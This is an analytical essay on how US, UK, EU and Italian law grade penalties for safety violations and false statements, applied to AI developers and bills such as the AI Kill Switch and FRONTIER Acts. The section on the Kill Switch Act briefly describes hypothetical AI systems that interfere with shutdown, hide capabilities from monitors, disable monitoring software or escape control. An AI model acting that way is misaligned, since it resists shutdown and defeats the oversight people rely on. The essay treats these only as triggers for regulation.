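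- **False statement.** He wrote in a required report that the unit had worked throughout. He faces up to two years and $10,000. Tampering with the monitoring equipment carries the same penalty.

A repeat offence doubles the maximum prison term in every grade.

Nobody has to be hurt for any of these offences. The rise from three years to 15 depends entirely on the manager's awareness of the danger, so he is just as guilty if the divers leave the water in time. A legislature could write a similar offence for releasing an AI model, but the word "imminent" would be hard to apply because the harm may come months later, through a user the developer has never met.

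Congress also wrote special rules for proving what an individual knew in an endangerment case. Only his own awareness or belief counts, so prosecutors cannot add his colleagues' knowledge to his, although a court allowed them to combine employees' knowledge against a company in the *Bank of New England* case. They can use circumstantial evidence, including steps he took to shield himself from information. Unlike wilful blindness under *Global-Tech*, such avoidance does not itself count as knowledge, but a jury may infer from it that he knew. A defendant has a defence if he proves, on the balance of probabilities, that the people in danger had consented and that the danger was a foreseeable hazard of their occupation, or of properly conducted medical or scientific experiments.

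The Act has no grade for recklessness. If the manager suspected that the unit had failed and went ahead anyway, the prosecutor must either settle for negligence, with its one-year maximum, or persuade the jury that he knew. Knowing endangerment partly fills the gap, since it requires him to know that he is putting others in danger, not that they will be injured. But it applies only if he also knowingly broke a rule. An AI law copied from this Act could easily leave the same gap for an executive who releases a model while suspecting that a safety fix has failed.

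Even the "knowing" grade does not always require knowledge of the danger. A company that knowingly puts a hazardous substance into a sewer is guilty if it "reasonably should have known" that the substance could injure someone. This offence can lead to three years in prison, and its standard is close to the "had reason to know" wording in the Hawley–Murphy bill.

Daily fines need a rule for counting violations. If one operational upset breaks the limits for several pollutants at once, the Act counts it as a single violation. An AI law would need a similar rule, because one faulty update could break the same safety requirement in millions of conversations.

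### A certificate with two maximum sentences

In 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Section 906 (18 U.S.C. § 1350) requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in writing that each periodic financial report complies fully with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, rising to 20 years and $5 million if the executive does so "willfully".

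This is the nearest model for a personal AI safety certificate, but its two grades barely differ. Both require the signer to know that the report is defective. The higher grade also requires wilfulness, which on the *Bryan* reading adds only an awareness that the conduct is unlawful. A chief executive who knowingly signs a false legal declaration can hardly believe that this is lawful, so almost anyone guilty of the lower grade would also be guilty of the higher one. A legislature that wanted two grades of false AI certificate would do better to base the higher one on a separate fact, such as the signer's knowledge that the lie hid a danger to life.

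The section is headed "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports", but its penalties apply only to someone who certifies, so an executive who refuses to sign breaches a duty without committing this offence. The section also has no offence of negligent certification. A chief executive who trusts the finance department and signs without reading cannot be convicted unless prosecutors prove wilful blindness. An AI law could deal with a missing signature more simply by making the certificate a condition of release.

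### Disobeying an order

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 requires a higher degree of fault for breaking a safety standard than for disobeying certain orders. Under section 820 of the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, a mine operator who breaks a safety standard commits a crime only if the breach is wilful. An operator who disobeys certain inspectors' orders, including orders to withdraw miners from danger, need only act knowingly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Willful Violation Of A Mandatory Health Or Safety Standard Or Withdrawal Order*, an archived guide for prosecutors, describes the same division. The division is easy to justify because an operator who has been given an order can't claim to have misunderstood the general rule.

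The maximum prison term, however, is one year in both cases, rising to five for a repeat offence. In 2006 Congress raised the maximum fine from $25,000 to $250,000 but left the prison term unchanged. Any director, officer or agent who knowingly authorised, ordered or carried out the violation faces the same penalties. For as long as the operator defies a withdrawal order, it must also pay full compensation, on top of wages, to the miners who should have left the mine.

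If no order has been issued, ignoring a known hazard is a civil matter unless prosecutors can prove wilfulness. The Act defines a "flagrant" violation as a reckless or repeated failure to make reasonable efforts to eliminate a known violation that caused, or could have been expected to cause, death or serious injury. This is among the closest descriptions in these statutes of a manager who reads a safety warning and carries on. The Code sets a civil penalty of up to $220,000, but the current maximum is higher because agencies adjust civil maximums for inflation.

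Disobeying an order is itself an offence under the Mine Act, but disobeying a compliance order under the Clean Water Act brings only a civil penalty, of up to $25,000 a day in the Code's text, again before adjustment for inflation. The Environmental Protection Agency must describe the violation in the order with reasonable specificity and serve a copy on the appropriate corporate officers. An officer who then lets the discharge continue will struggle to deny that the violation is knowing, so the order helps prosecutors prove a more serious grade of the original offence.

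A halt order for AI models could work in either way. A crime of disobedience is easier to prove, particularly where experts disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The prosecutor would need to show only that the order existed, that the executive knew of it and that the training or release continued. But a company could be guilty of disobeying an order that turned out to be unnecessary, which makes a quick appeal more important.

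### When only a death makes it a crime

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers most private workplaces in the United States. Its main criminal provision, in 29 U.S.C. § 666, applies to an employer who wilfully breaks a safety standard only if the breach causes an employee's death. The maximum prison term is six months, or one year for a repeat offence.

An employer who knows that a trench needs supports, but sends workers in without them to save a day, could go to prison if the wall collapses and kills someone. If the collapse crushes a worker's legs instead, or happens while the workers are at lunch, the employer faces only a civil penalty for the same decision. The common view that a death makes a wrong worse can justify a longer sentence when someone dies, but it is a poor reason for having no offence at all when everyone survives.

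The offence also applies only if the person killed was an employee and the employer broke a specific standard, rule, order or regulation. The Act separately imposes a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, including those no specific rule covers, but breaching it brings only civil penalties, even if someone dies. Many AI duties are similarly general because regulators cannot yet write detailed technical standards. An AI offence with this Act's limits would not cover a reckless release that nearly killed a thousand members of the public, and might not cover one that killed them.

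### Misleading a regulator, with time to correct

In 2000, after deaths linked to faulty Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles, Congress created an offence for people who hide vehicle defects. Section 30170 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code raises the maximum sentence for the general false-statement offence, section 1001 of Title 18, from five years to 15. The higher maximum applies if the falsehood or concealment concerns the reports that vehicle makers must give to the Department of Transportation, the offender specifically intends to mislead the Secretary of Transportation, and the defect has already killed or seriously injured someone.

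A manager who hides a deadly brake fault before the first crash therefore faces only the ordinary maximum penalty, even though disclosing the fault then could save the most lives. The Clean Water Act's endangerment offence does not require that anyone has already been harmed.

A person escapes the penalties of section 30170 if he did not know that the violation would result in a fatal or serious accident, and if he corrects the false or missing report within a reasonable time. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criminal safe harbor provision* (2013) requires the agency to receive the correction within 30 days of the date the person made the false report or the date the missing report was due.

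The time runs from the report, even if the person realises only later that it was false. A manager who confesses after three months is therefore too late to use the provision. This makes it hard to lie for a year and then claim protection when investigators arrive, but it also removes one reason to confess after the first month. The knowledge condition is lenient, because someone who thought an accident merely possible did not know that one would happen. The protection covers only penalties "under this subsection", which on a plain reading leaves the ordinary five-year offence available to prosecutors.

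A similar rule would suit AI incident reports. It matters more for a manager who plays down an incident under pressure and regrets it a week later than for an engineer who makes an honest mistake. Letting the manager correct her report gives the regulator the truth while it is still useful. Many first reports will contain honest mistakes because engineers write them quickly and from incomplete logs, but these would not meet the test of specific intention.

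The Attorney General may bring a case under section 30170 only at the request of the Secretary of Transportation. This puts the decision with people who understand vehicle defects, but it also lets a regulator block a charge to protect its relations with the industry.

### One maximum for almost everything in Britain

British safety law leaves most of the grading to the judge. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 33* (1974) makes it an offence to breach an employer's general duties or to contravene a prohibition notice, which is an inspector's order that an employer stop an activity that risks serious personal injury. The section does not mention any state of mind for either offence. An employer commits the second offence by continuing the work, whether or not anyone is hurt.

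State of mind matters more for false statements. In Britain, a person commits an offence by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement, either when the law requires the information or to obtain an official document. All the US false-statement offences described above require knowledge, but the British offence also covers a manager who signs a safety declaration suspecting that it may be wrong and not caring.

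SDS Manager's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act (HSWA) 1974 Overview* gives the maximum penalty for breaching the general duties as two years in prison and an unlimited fine in England and Wales. The Act's penalty schedule sets the same maximum for breaching a prohibition notice or making a false statement, so a careless employer and a defiant one face the same maximum. Judges in England and Wales distinguish between them at sentencing, using guidelines that rank culpability from low to very high and factor in both the harm risked and the harm caused. This system is flexible, but no one can tell from the conviction alone how blameworthy the offender was.

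Section 37 of the same Act makes a director, manager or similar officer guilty of the company's offence if it was committed with his consent or connivance, or was attributable to his neglect. Consent and connivance imply that he knew what was happening, but neglect does not. An officer who should have made sure that the company obeyed a prohibition notice, and failed to, could therefore go to prison. Under the Mine Act, a comparable officer is liable only if he knowingly authorised, ordered or carried out the disobedience.

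The Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates social media and search services in the UK, goes further by identifying the responsible person in advance. Ofcom, the regulator, can require a company to supply information and to name a senior manager who can ensure that it complies. The company commits an offence if it ignores the request, or if it knowingly or recklessly gives false information. The named manager also commits an offence if she fails to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offence. Both offences carry up to two years in prison. Nobody has to work out afterwards who was in charge, and the manager knows she needs to check the answers. The Act also makes it a crime to defy, without reasonable excuse, certain final decisions by Ofcom about protecting children. For breaches of most of the Act's safety duties, though, the penalty is a fine on the company.

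The 2026 rule makes companies guilty of their senior managers' crimes, the reverse of section 37. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that a company can be liable even when it is the victim of its own manager's offence. Prosecutors can still use the older "directing mind" test instead, according to an analysis on Mondaq. The new rule adds little where the law places a duty directly on the employer and requires no guilty state of mind. It matters for false statements, because prosecutors can now use a senior manager's knowledge or recklessness to convict the company.

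Under the two rules together, if a senior manager recklessly signs a false safety statement, the company is guilty too. A director whose neglect allowed the signing might then be guilty under section 37, even if he knew nothing about the statement. Courts have had only a few months to consider the new rule, so this reading is untested.

### Where the penalties look inconsistent

The table shows the maximum penalties for an individual's first offence. It has two columns for fines because section 3571 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets general limits that override a lower fine in the statute that creates the offence, unless that statute expressly exempts the offence. None of these offences is exempt, so the higher figure applies. It can rise further if the offence produced a large gain or loss.

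| Conduct | State of mind | Must harm occur? | Maximum prison term | Fine in the offence itself | General limit on the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a water pollution rule | Negligent | No | 1 year | $25,000 a day | $100,000 |
| Breaking a water pollution rule | Knowing | No | 3 years | $50,000 a day | $250,000 |
| Breaking a water pollution rule and endangering someone | Knowing, as to both the breach and the danger | No | 15 years | $250,000 | $250,000 |
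| False statement in water pollution records | Knowing | No | 2 years | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| False certificate with company accounts | Knowing | No | 10 years | $1 million | $250,000 |
| False certificate with company accounts | Knowing and wilful | No | 20 years | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Breaking a mine safety standard | Wilful | No | 1 year | $250,000 | $100,000, or $250,000 if someone dies |
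| Disobeying a mine safety order | Knowing | No | 1 year | $250,000 | $100,000, or $250,000 if someone dies |
| False statement in mine safety records | Knowing | No | 5 years | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Breaking a workplace safety standard | Wilful | Yes, an employee's death | 6 months | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| False statement in workplace safety records | Knowing | No | 6 months | $10,000 | $5,000 |
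| Misleading the regulator about a vehicle defect | Specific intention to mislead | Yes, death or serious injury from the defect | 15 years | Refers to the general limit | $250,000 |
| Disobeying a UK prohibition notice | None stated | No | 2 years | Unlimited | Not applicable |
| False safety statement (UK 1974 Act) | Knowing or reckless | No | 2 years | Unlimited | Not applicable |

Most of these laws punish dangerous or dishonest conduct before anyone is hurt. The exceptions are the workplace offence, which requires a death, and the vehicle offence, which requires an earlier injury or death caused by the defect.

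The prison terms follow no common scale. A knowingly false statement carries a maximum of six months if it concerns workplace safety, two years for water pollution, five for mine safety and at least ten for company accounts. Prosecutors can reduce the difference by charging the general false-statement offence, section 1001, instead. Under the specific statutes, though, the maximum sentence for deceiving investors is at least 20 times that for deceiving a workplace safety inspector.

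Congress also punished lying more severely than dangerous conduct in one statute and less severely in another. A mine operator faces up to five years in prison for a false entry in a safety record and up to one year for knowingly keeping miners underground after an order to withdraw them. Under the Clean Water Act, a false entry carries a lighter penalty than a knowing violation. Under the workplace safety statute, someone who tips off an employer about an inspection faces up to six months in prison, the same maximum as an employer whose wilful violation kills a worker.

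History explains some of these differences in penalties better than any theory of blame. Congress wrote the provisions at different times, several after a particular scandal, and did not align the older ones with the newer. The Code's amendment notes record increases in the workplace Act's civil penalties in 1990 but no change to the six-month maximum, which dates from 1970. A drafter who copied the penalty for an AI offence from the nearest existing statute could therefore end up with six months or 20 years for much the same lie, depending on the statute.

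A fine at the general limit would have little effect on a large AI company. For an organisation convicted of a felony, meaning a crime with a maximum prison term of more than one year, that limit is $500,000, or 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The alternative limit is twice the gross gain or loss from the offence, so an unlawful release that earned $40 million could lead to an $80 million fine. A judge can decline to use this limit if the calculation would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing, as it might where a company sells several models in one subscription. An officer's fine is harder to treat as a business cost, because the company may not pay it unless the court finds that state law expressly allows it.

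## What AI safety laws in force punish

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that fine AI companies for safety violations, but none of these laws provides for prison. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. In Italy, leaving certain AI systems unsafe has been a crime since 30 September 2026.

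### Misleading the public in three American states

SB 53 does not specify a state of mind for a false statement about catastrophic risk, but it exempts only statements that are both honest and reasonable. The fault required is therefore close to ordinary civil negligence, a lower standard than the gross deviation from reasonable care that the Model Penal Code requires for criminal negligence.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) sets the same maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, for a company that lies and one that is careless. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. A judge could presumably treat a lie as more severe, but the Act doesn't specify this. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model and lies about its dangers breaks the law without facing this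 penalty.

SB 53 bans "misleading" statements as well as false ones, so a company could be liable for an accurate list of successful safety tests that leaves out a failed one. In this respect the ban is wider than several appeals courts' reading of section 1001, the federal false-statement offence.

New York's original RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) set a different standard, forbidding developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's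 law.

The amended Act bans false statements much as California's law does, according to a comparison by Wilson Sonsini. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments capped the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, instead of $10 million, and the penalty for a later one at $3 million, instead of $30 million. New York thus made the violation easier to prove and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Those changes are reasonable together if a law has only one grade of violation, since a careless company deserves a smaller penalty than a dishonest one. But the legislature could have kept the old penalties for knowing falsehoods and added the new ones for careless statements.

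Illinois copied both the ban and New York's penalties in Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only the state can enforce the law, so people harmed by a false statement cannot sue under it.

### What an audit adds

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework can still pass. The law firm Akerman finds no such audit requirement in the California and New York laws.

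The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, and keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

These rules will help investigators prove what a company knew. Suppose an auditor reports in March that a developer skipped a hacking evaluation that its framework requires, and in May the developer announces that it complies with the framework. The developer could hardly claim it spoke in good faith, because the auditor had already told it about the missing evaluation. Without the audit, an investigator would have to find an engineer who remembered the missing evaluation and could show that the executives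 had heard about it.

The violations McDermott lists under the Illinois law lead only to civil penalties on developers. They include failing to obtain an audit, but the list has no penalty for an auditor who knowingly approves a false report. Akerman loosely compares the Illinois approach to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. But securities law goes further, because an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act.

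### Carrying on in breach of a safety framework

None of the three state laws creates a procedure for ordering a developer to halt a model, but California and Illinois penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to suspend any model that can design a pathogen, then keeps such a model running, it owes a penalty even though no official ordered it to stop. A company that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" would be much harder to penalise for the same conduct. This is a good reason not to criminalise breaches of the duty in its current form, because managers at the most cautious companies would face the greatest risk of prosecution.

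The Illinois and New York laws give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California's gives them 15 days. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so managers who have the relevant logs can't delay the deadline by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion.

The incident report California requires must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The list doesn't include when employees first noticed the problem or whom they told, although those facts may determine whether the company was careless or deliberately ignored a warning. Some near misses will go unreported because, according to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed several categories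 of incident to those that result in harm.

Whistleblowers could supply some of the missing evidence. California and Illinois protect certain employees from retaliation for reporting catastrophic risks, but New York's law does not, according to DLA Piper (2026).

### The European Union's fines

The EU makes fault part of the violation. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, if the provider "intentionally or negligently" does any of the following:

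- breaks the Act's rules for such models;
- ignores a formal request for information, or answers it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure under Article 93, such as a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- denies the Commission access to the model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has had the power to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

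Article 101 covers both lying to the regulator and refusing to withdraw a dangerous model. Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that ignores one can be fined 3% of its turnover. But restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model only limits other people's access to it, so a company could take the model off the European market and keep training it.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the maximum fine is the same for negligent and intentional infringements. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when setting the fine, but the article doesn't separately mention the degree of fault. Article 99, which covers most of the Act's other rules, lists whether an infringement was intentional or negligent as a factor in setting fines. It also sets a lower maximum for giving national authorities misleading information in answer to a request.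 For most companies, that maximum is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher.

In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar fault requirement in data protection law. It held that a regulator can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement, but that the company's management need not have known about it. The company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew which rule it was breaking. If the Court reads Article 101 in the same way, a company could not avoid a fine by keeping its executives ignorant. It might still avoid one by showing that a careful company could have misread a new and unclear rule in the same way.

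### Italy's new crime

Italy's parliament decided that fines were not enough. In Law 132 of September 2025, it delegated to the government the task of creating intentional or negligent offences for people who omit AI safety measures and thereby cause a concrete danger. According to Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale*, the government adopted Legislative Decree 160 on 9 September 2026, and the decree took effect three weeks later.

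The decree adds Article 437-bis to the penal code. It applies to people who fail to adopt the required safety or human oversight measures when designing, training, producing or marketing a high-risk AI system. The AI Act defines high-risk systems mainly by their use. Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) gives the example of a system that controls traffic lights, not one that only analyses traffic.

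The omission must endanger someone's life or safety, or the security of the state, but no one has to be hurt. The traffic-light developer could be guilty if the missing safeguard created a danger of collisions, even if none occurred. Open explains that the oversight measures must allow a person to notice anomalies and, if necessary, interrupt the system's use. A developer that leaves out the means of stopping a high-risk system may therefore commit a crime if the omission endangers people.

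Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia* reports that gross negligence reduces the sentence by one-sixth to one-third. The table applies those reductions to the prison terms for an intentional omission.

| Conduct | State of mind | Danger to life or safety | Danger to state security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting safety or oversight measures | Intentional | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 8 years |
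| Omitting safety or oversight measures | Grossly negligent | 8 months to 4 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months to 6 years 8 months |
| Altering a high-risk system | Intentional | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

In Italy, the difference between the penalties for intention and gross negligence is surprisingly small. By comparison, under the US Clean Water Act, the maximum prison term for a knowing violation is three times that for a negligent one. Because the Italian sentencing ranges overlap, an engineer who carelessly left out a safeguard could get a longer sentence than a manager who left it out on purpose to save money. Italian courts also treat a person who foresees a result and accepts it as acting intentionally, so the higher range covers some conduct that American lawyers would call reckless.

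Professional users of high-risk systems, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, are guilty only if they intentionally omit human oversight. An earlier draft treated them like developers. The final version is easier to defend because a hospital usually knows much less than the developer about how the system can fail.

The government defended the limit to gross negligence, which it took from an Italian law on medical errors, in a report on the draft, the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). It did not want every departure from a technical standard to be a crime, because AI changes quickly and developers have to deal with national, European and international standards at once. This answers part of an objection by the legal scholar Picotti, who had criticised parliament for delegating the new offences without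 clear guiding criteria. Courts will still have to decide which departures are gross.

The government also lowered the maximum sentence for an omission that endangers public safety, from eight years in its June draft to five in the final decree. The draft grouped this danger with danger to state security, while the final decree groups it with danger to an individual. A developer whose omission endangers a whole city therefore faces the same sentencing range as one whose omission endangers a single patient, unless state security is also at risk.

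Article 437-bis does not punish false safety certification in itself, because the crime is omitting the measures. It also appears not to cover many frontier models, since the AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would probably commit the offence only if it also supplied a high-risk system.

Companies can be liable too. The draft set a fine of 600 to 1,000 "quotas", units that a judge values according to the company's finances. The final decree appears to have kept this approach, according to Mondaq. At the general maximum of €1,549 per quota, the largest fine is about €1.5 million. Under the draft, a court could also suspend a company's licences or bar it from public contracts, but could not ban it from operating, because the government considered such a ban disproportionate. Italian law also gives a company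 a defence if, among other conditions, it had effectively implemented a suitable compliance programme. British law offers no such defence when a company is liable for a senior manager's crime.

Justice Minister Carlo Nordio denied that the government was trying to solve every problem with criminal law. He said the offence filled gaps that appear with new technologies, as reported in LaPresse's *Intelligenza artificiale, Nordio annuncia un nuovo reato* (2026). In early October 2026 the offence had been in force for only a week, so it was too early to tell whether prosecutors would use it.

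### Lies under a voluntary agreement

American law can punish an AI executive for lying to the federal government even if no AI law required the statement. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and which no court can enforce. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

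A company does not commit a crime by breaking its promises under the accord. But section 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make false statements on any matter within federal jurisdiction, including statements that people volunteer. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court reinstated charges against a man who had falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped. The Court read "jurisdiction" to include an agency's authorised investigations, even if the agency cannot issue binding decisions on the matter.

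Suppose an auditor tells an executive that her company's controls have failed, and she then tells the federal official overseeing the accord that they passed. She could face up to five years in prison if checking the controls is one of the official's authorised functions. If she says nothing, she is probably safe, because *Safavian* requires a legal duty to disclose and a voluntary accord does not create one. A false report that goes only to the company's own board committee would normally fall outside section 1001, unless it was part of a matter a federal agency was handling.

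State criminal law can fill part of the gap for reports to state officials. In New York, it is a misdemeanour to give a public office a document for its records knowing that it contains false information. If the person also intends to defraud the state, it is a felony punishable by up to four years in prison. Although the RAISE Act provides only for civil penalties, a manager who files a false incident report under it could therefore be prosecuted if they knew it was false, but not if they were merely careless. General criminal law thus already draws some of the distinctions between levels of fault that the Act lacks.

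### Whether a fine is just a cost

Civil penalties have advantages for new safety duties. The state can penalise a false statement without proving beyond reasonable doubt what any particular person knew. It can also penalise careless companies without treating their staff as criminals. Hochul's complaint about unclear duties would be far more serious if a violation could lead to prison. If a rule is unclear, a court can settle its meaning in a case where the first defendant risks a modest fine rather than prison.

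Heavier penalties might also make companies say less. In the online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant argues that even the present ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because a court might find what they say misleading. The objection has some force for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but less for official documents, because large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model.

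The main objection to civil penalties is that rich companies can pay them and carry on. The table shows the largest penalty under each law for one violation by a company with annual revenue of 20 billion dollars or euros, depending on the law. The last column shows how long the company takes to earn revenue equal to the penalty.

| Law | Largest penalty | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 26 minutes |
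| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Italy, company fine under the draft | €1.5 million | 41 minutes |
| EU, misleading a national authority | €200 million | Under 4 days |
| EU, Article 101 | €600 million | 11 days |

A company that cared only about money would compare the profit from a violation with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If it could make an extra $50 million by hiding a failed test and launching early, and put its chance of being caught at one in four, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make the lie unprofitable. California's maximum fine is $1 million. For the company in the table, half the maximum fine under Article 101 would be enough.

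California's maximum penalty applies to each violation, so it could deter companies more than its size suggests if a court counts many violations. A company might repeat the same false claim in a framework, a system card and several letters to officials. But SB 53 has no detailed rule for counting violations, so the company's lawyers would argue that these amount to only one. A public finding that a company lied about safety could also cost it far more than the penalty by damaging its standing with customers, investors and staff.

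California's legislators considered a maximum penalty of $10 million before reducing it to $1 million, and New York later made the same cut to its penalty for a first violation. Even $10 million would be only about four and a half hours' revenue for the company in the table. A maximum set as a percentage of turnover, as in the EU, rises as a company grows, without new legislation.

A larger fine still falls on the company, and so on its shareholders. The executive who approved the lie may have received a bonus for the early launch and changed jobs before the authorities discovered the lie. A legislature that wants to deter such executives needs a penalty that applies to them personally, which could be a civil fine or a ban on holding a similar post rather than prison.

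## AI bills with shutdown orders and prison terms

Legislators have proposed bills that go beyond current law and would either let an official order a company to stop a model or send people to prison for safety violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an early attempt, California's Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. Congress had enacted none of the federal bills below by early October 2026. In September a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up the pending bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

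### A certificate under penalty of perjury

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass-casualty attacks and similar harms, and to keep the ability to shut those models down. Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to certify the company's compliance. A later draft added the words "under penalty of perjury", so a knowingly false certificate could have been a felony.

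Perjury in California carries two, three or four years in prison. It means wilfully stating as true something material that one knows to be false. Opponents of Wiener's AI bill, including the investment firms Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how strangers would misuse a model. Wiener replied that only someone who deliberately lied to the state could be guilty.

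Wiener was right about the general rule, but a cautious officer still had some reason to worry. Section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An officer who certified compliance without checking could therefore be at risk, although she would have a defence if she believed the statement. The certificate also mixed facts, such as whether a test took place, with opinions on which experts disagree, such as whether the company took enough care to prevent a catastrophe. For an opinion, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the officer did not hold the view she signed.

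In August 2024 Wiener agreed to replace the perjury clause with civil penalties, leaving the bill with no criminal penalties. He maintained that opponents had misrepresented the clause and that a civil penalty would be enough to deter people from lying to the government. A narrower amendment could have kept perjury for specific facts, such as which tests the company ran and which results the officer read, and removed it for the overall judgement. That would have met the fair part of the objection while keeping deliberate lies about test results a crime.

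Newsom still vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

### A shutdown order enforced by fines

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu proposed in July 2026, contains no criminal offence. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, it initially covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if they also offer the system to others. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a company to act after deciding that one of these incidents had occurred outside a test:

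- somebody or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- the system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system escaped control, meaning that it pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

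The process would then run as follows:

1. The Secretary orders action in proportion to the incident, such as cutting off users or shutting the system down.
2. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model and its activity records, warns users and confirms that it has obeyed.
3. The Secretary checks this through an audit, an inspection or technical data.
4. The company has 48 hours from the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary gives no answer within five days, the request fails.
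5. The company has 60 days from the order to seek review by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order. The bill does not specify when an order expires or how quickly the court must rule.

The Secretary could not issue an emergency order on the basis of a warning alone. If testers found in a controlled exercise that a model disables its monitoring software, the Secretary would have to wait until an incident occurred in real use. Under the bill, the Secretary would consider requiring companies to be able to respond in stages to a "credible risk", but the emergency power applies only after an incident. The suggested actions cover running the system and giving people access to it, but do not mention training, so a company might argue that an order to shut down one model did not stop it from training a successor.

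The maximum civil penalty is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules. The higher maximum covers all of a company's duties after an order, so notifying users late carries the same maximum as refusing to stop. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $20 million is a little over a third of a day's revenue. Such a company could afford to keep paying for some time, and might do so if it feared losing its customers to a rival.

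The government would not have to prove any state of mind. The Secretary must consider the company's culpability, its good-faith efforts and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily, but only when setting the amount of the penalty. A minor violation, or one caused by a technical defect, does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception is sensible for a faulty log, but read literally, it would also excuse a company whose defective switch left a dangerous model running for four weeks after a shutdown order.

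General criminal law would fill part of the gap. An executive who told the Secretary that the model was off, knowing it was still running, could face up to five years in prison under section 1001, the federal false-statement offence. If she openly refused to switch it off, only the company would face a penalty. Punishing the lie more harshly can be defended, because the government can ask a court to intervene if it meets an open refusal, but may stop looking if it is falsely told the model is off.

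### Ten years for wilful defiance

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Jay Obernolte, would make defying a halt order a crime. A person who wilfully violates an emergency order, or wilfully directs, induces or procures a violation, could go to prison for up to ten years and be fined up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, a mine operator who knowingly disobeys an order to withdraw miners from danger faces at most one year in prison for a first offence.

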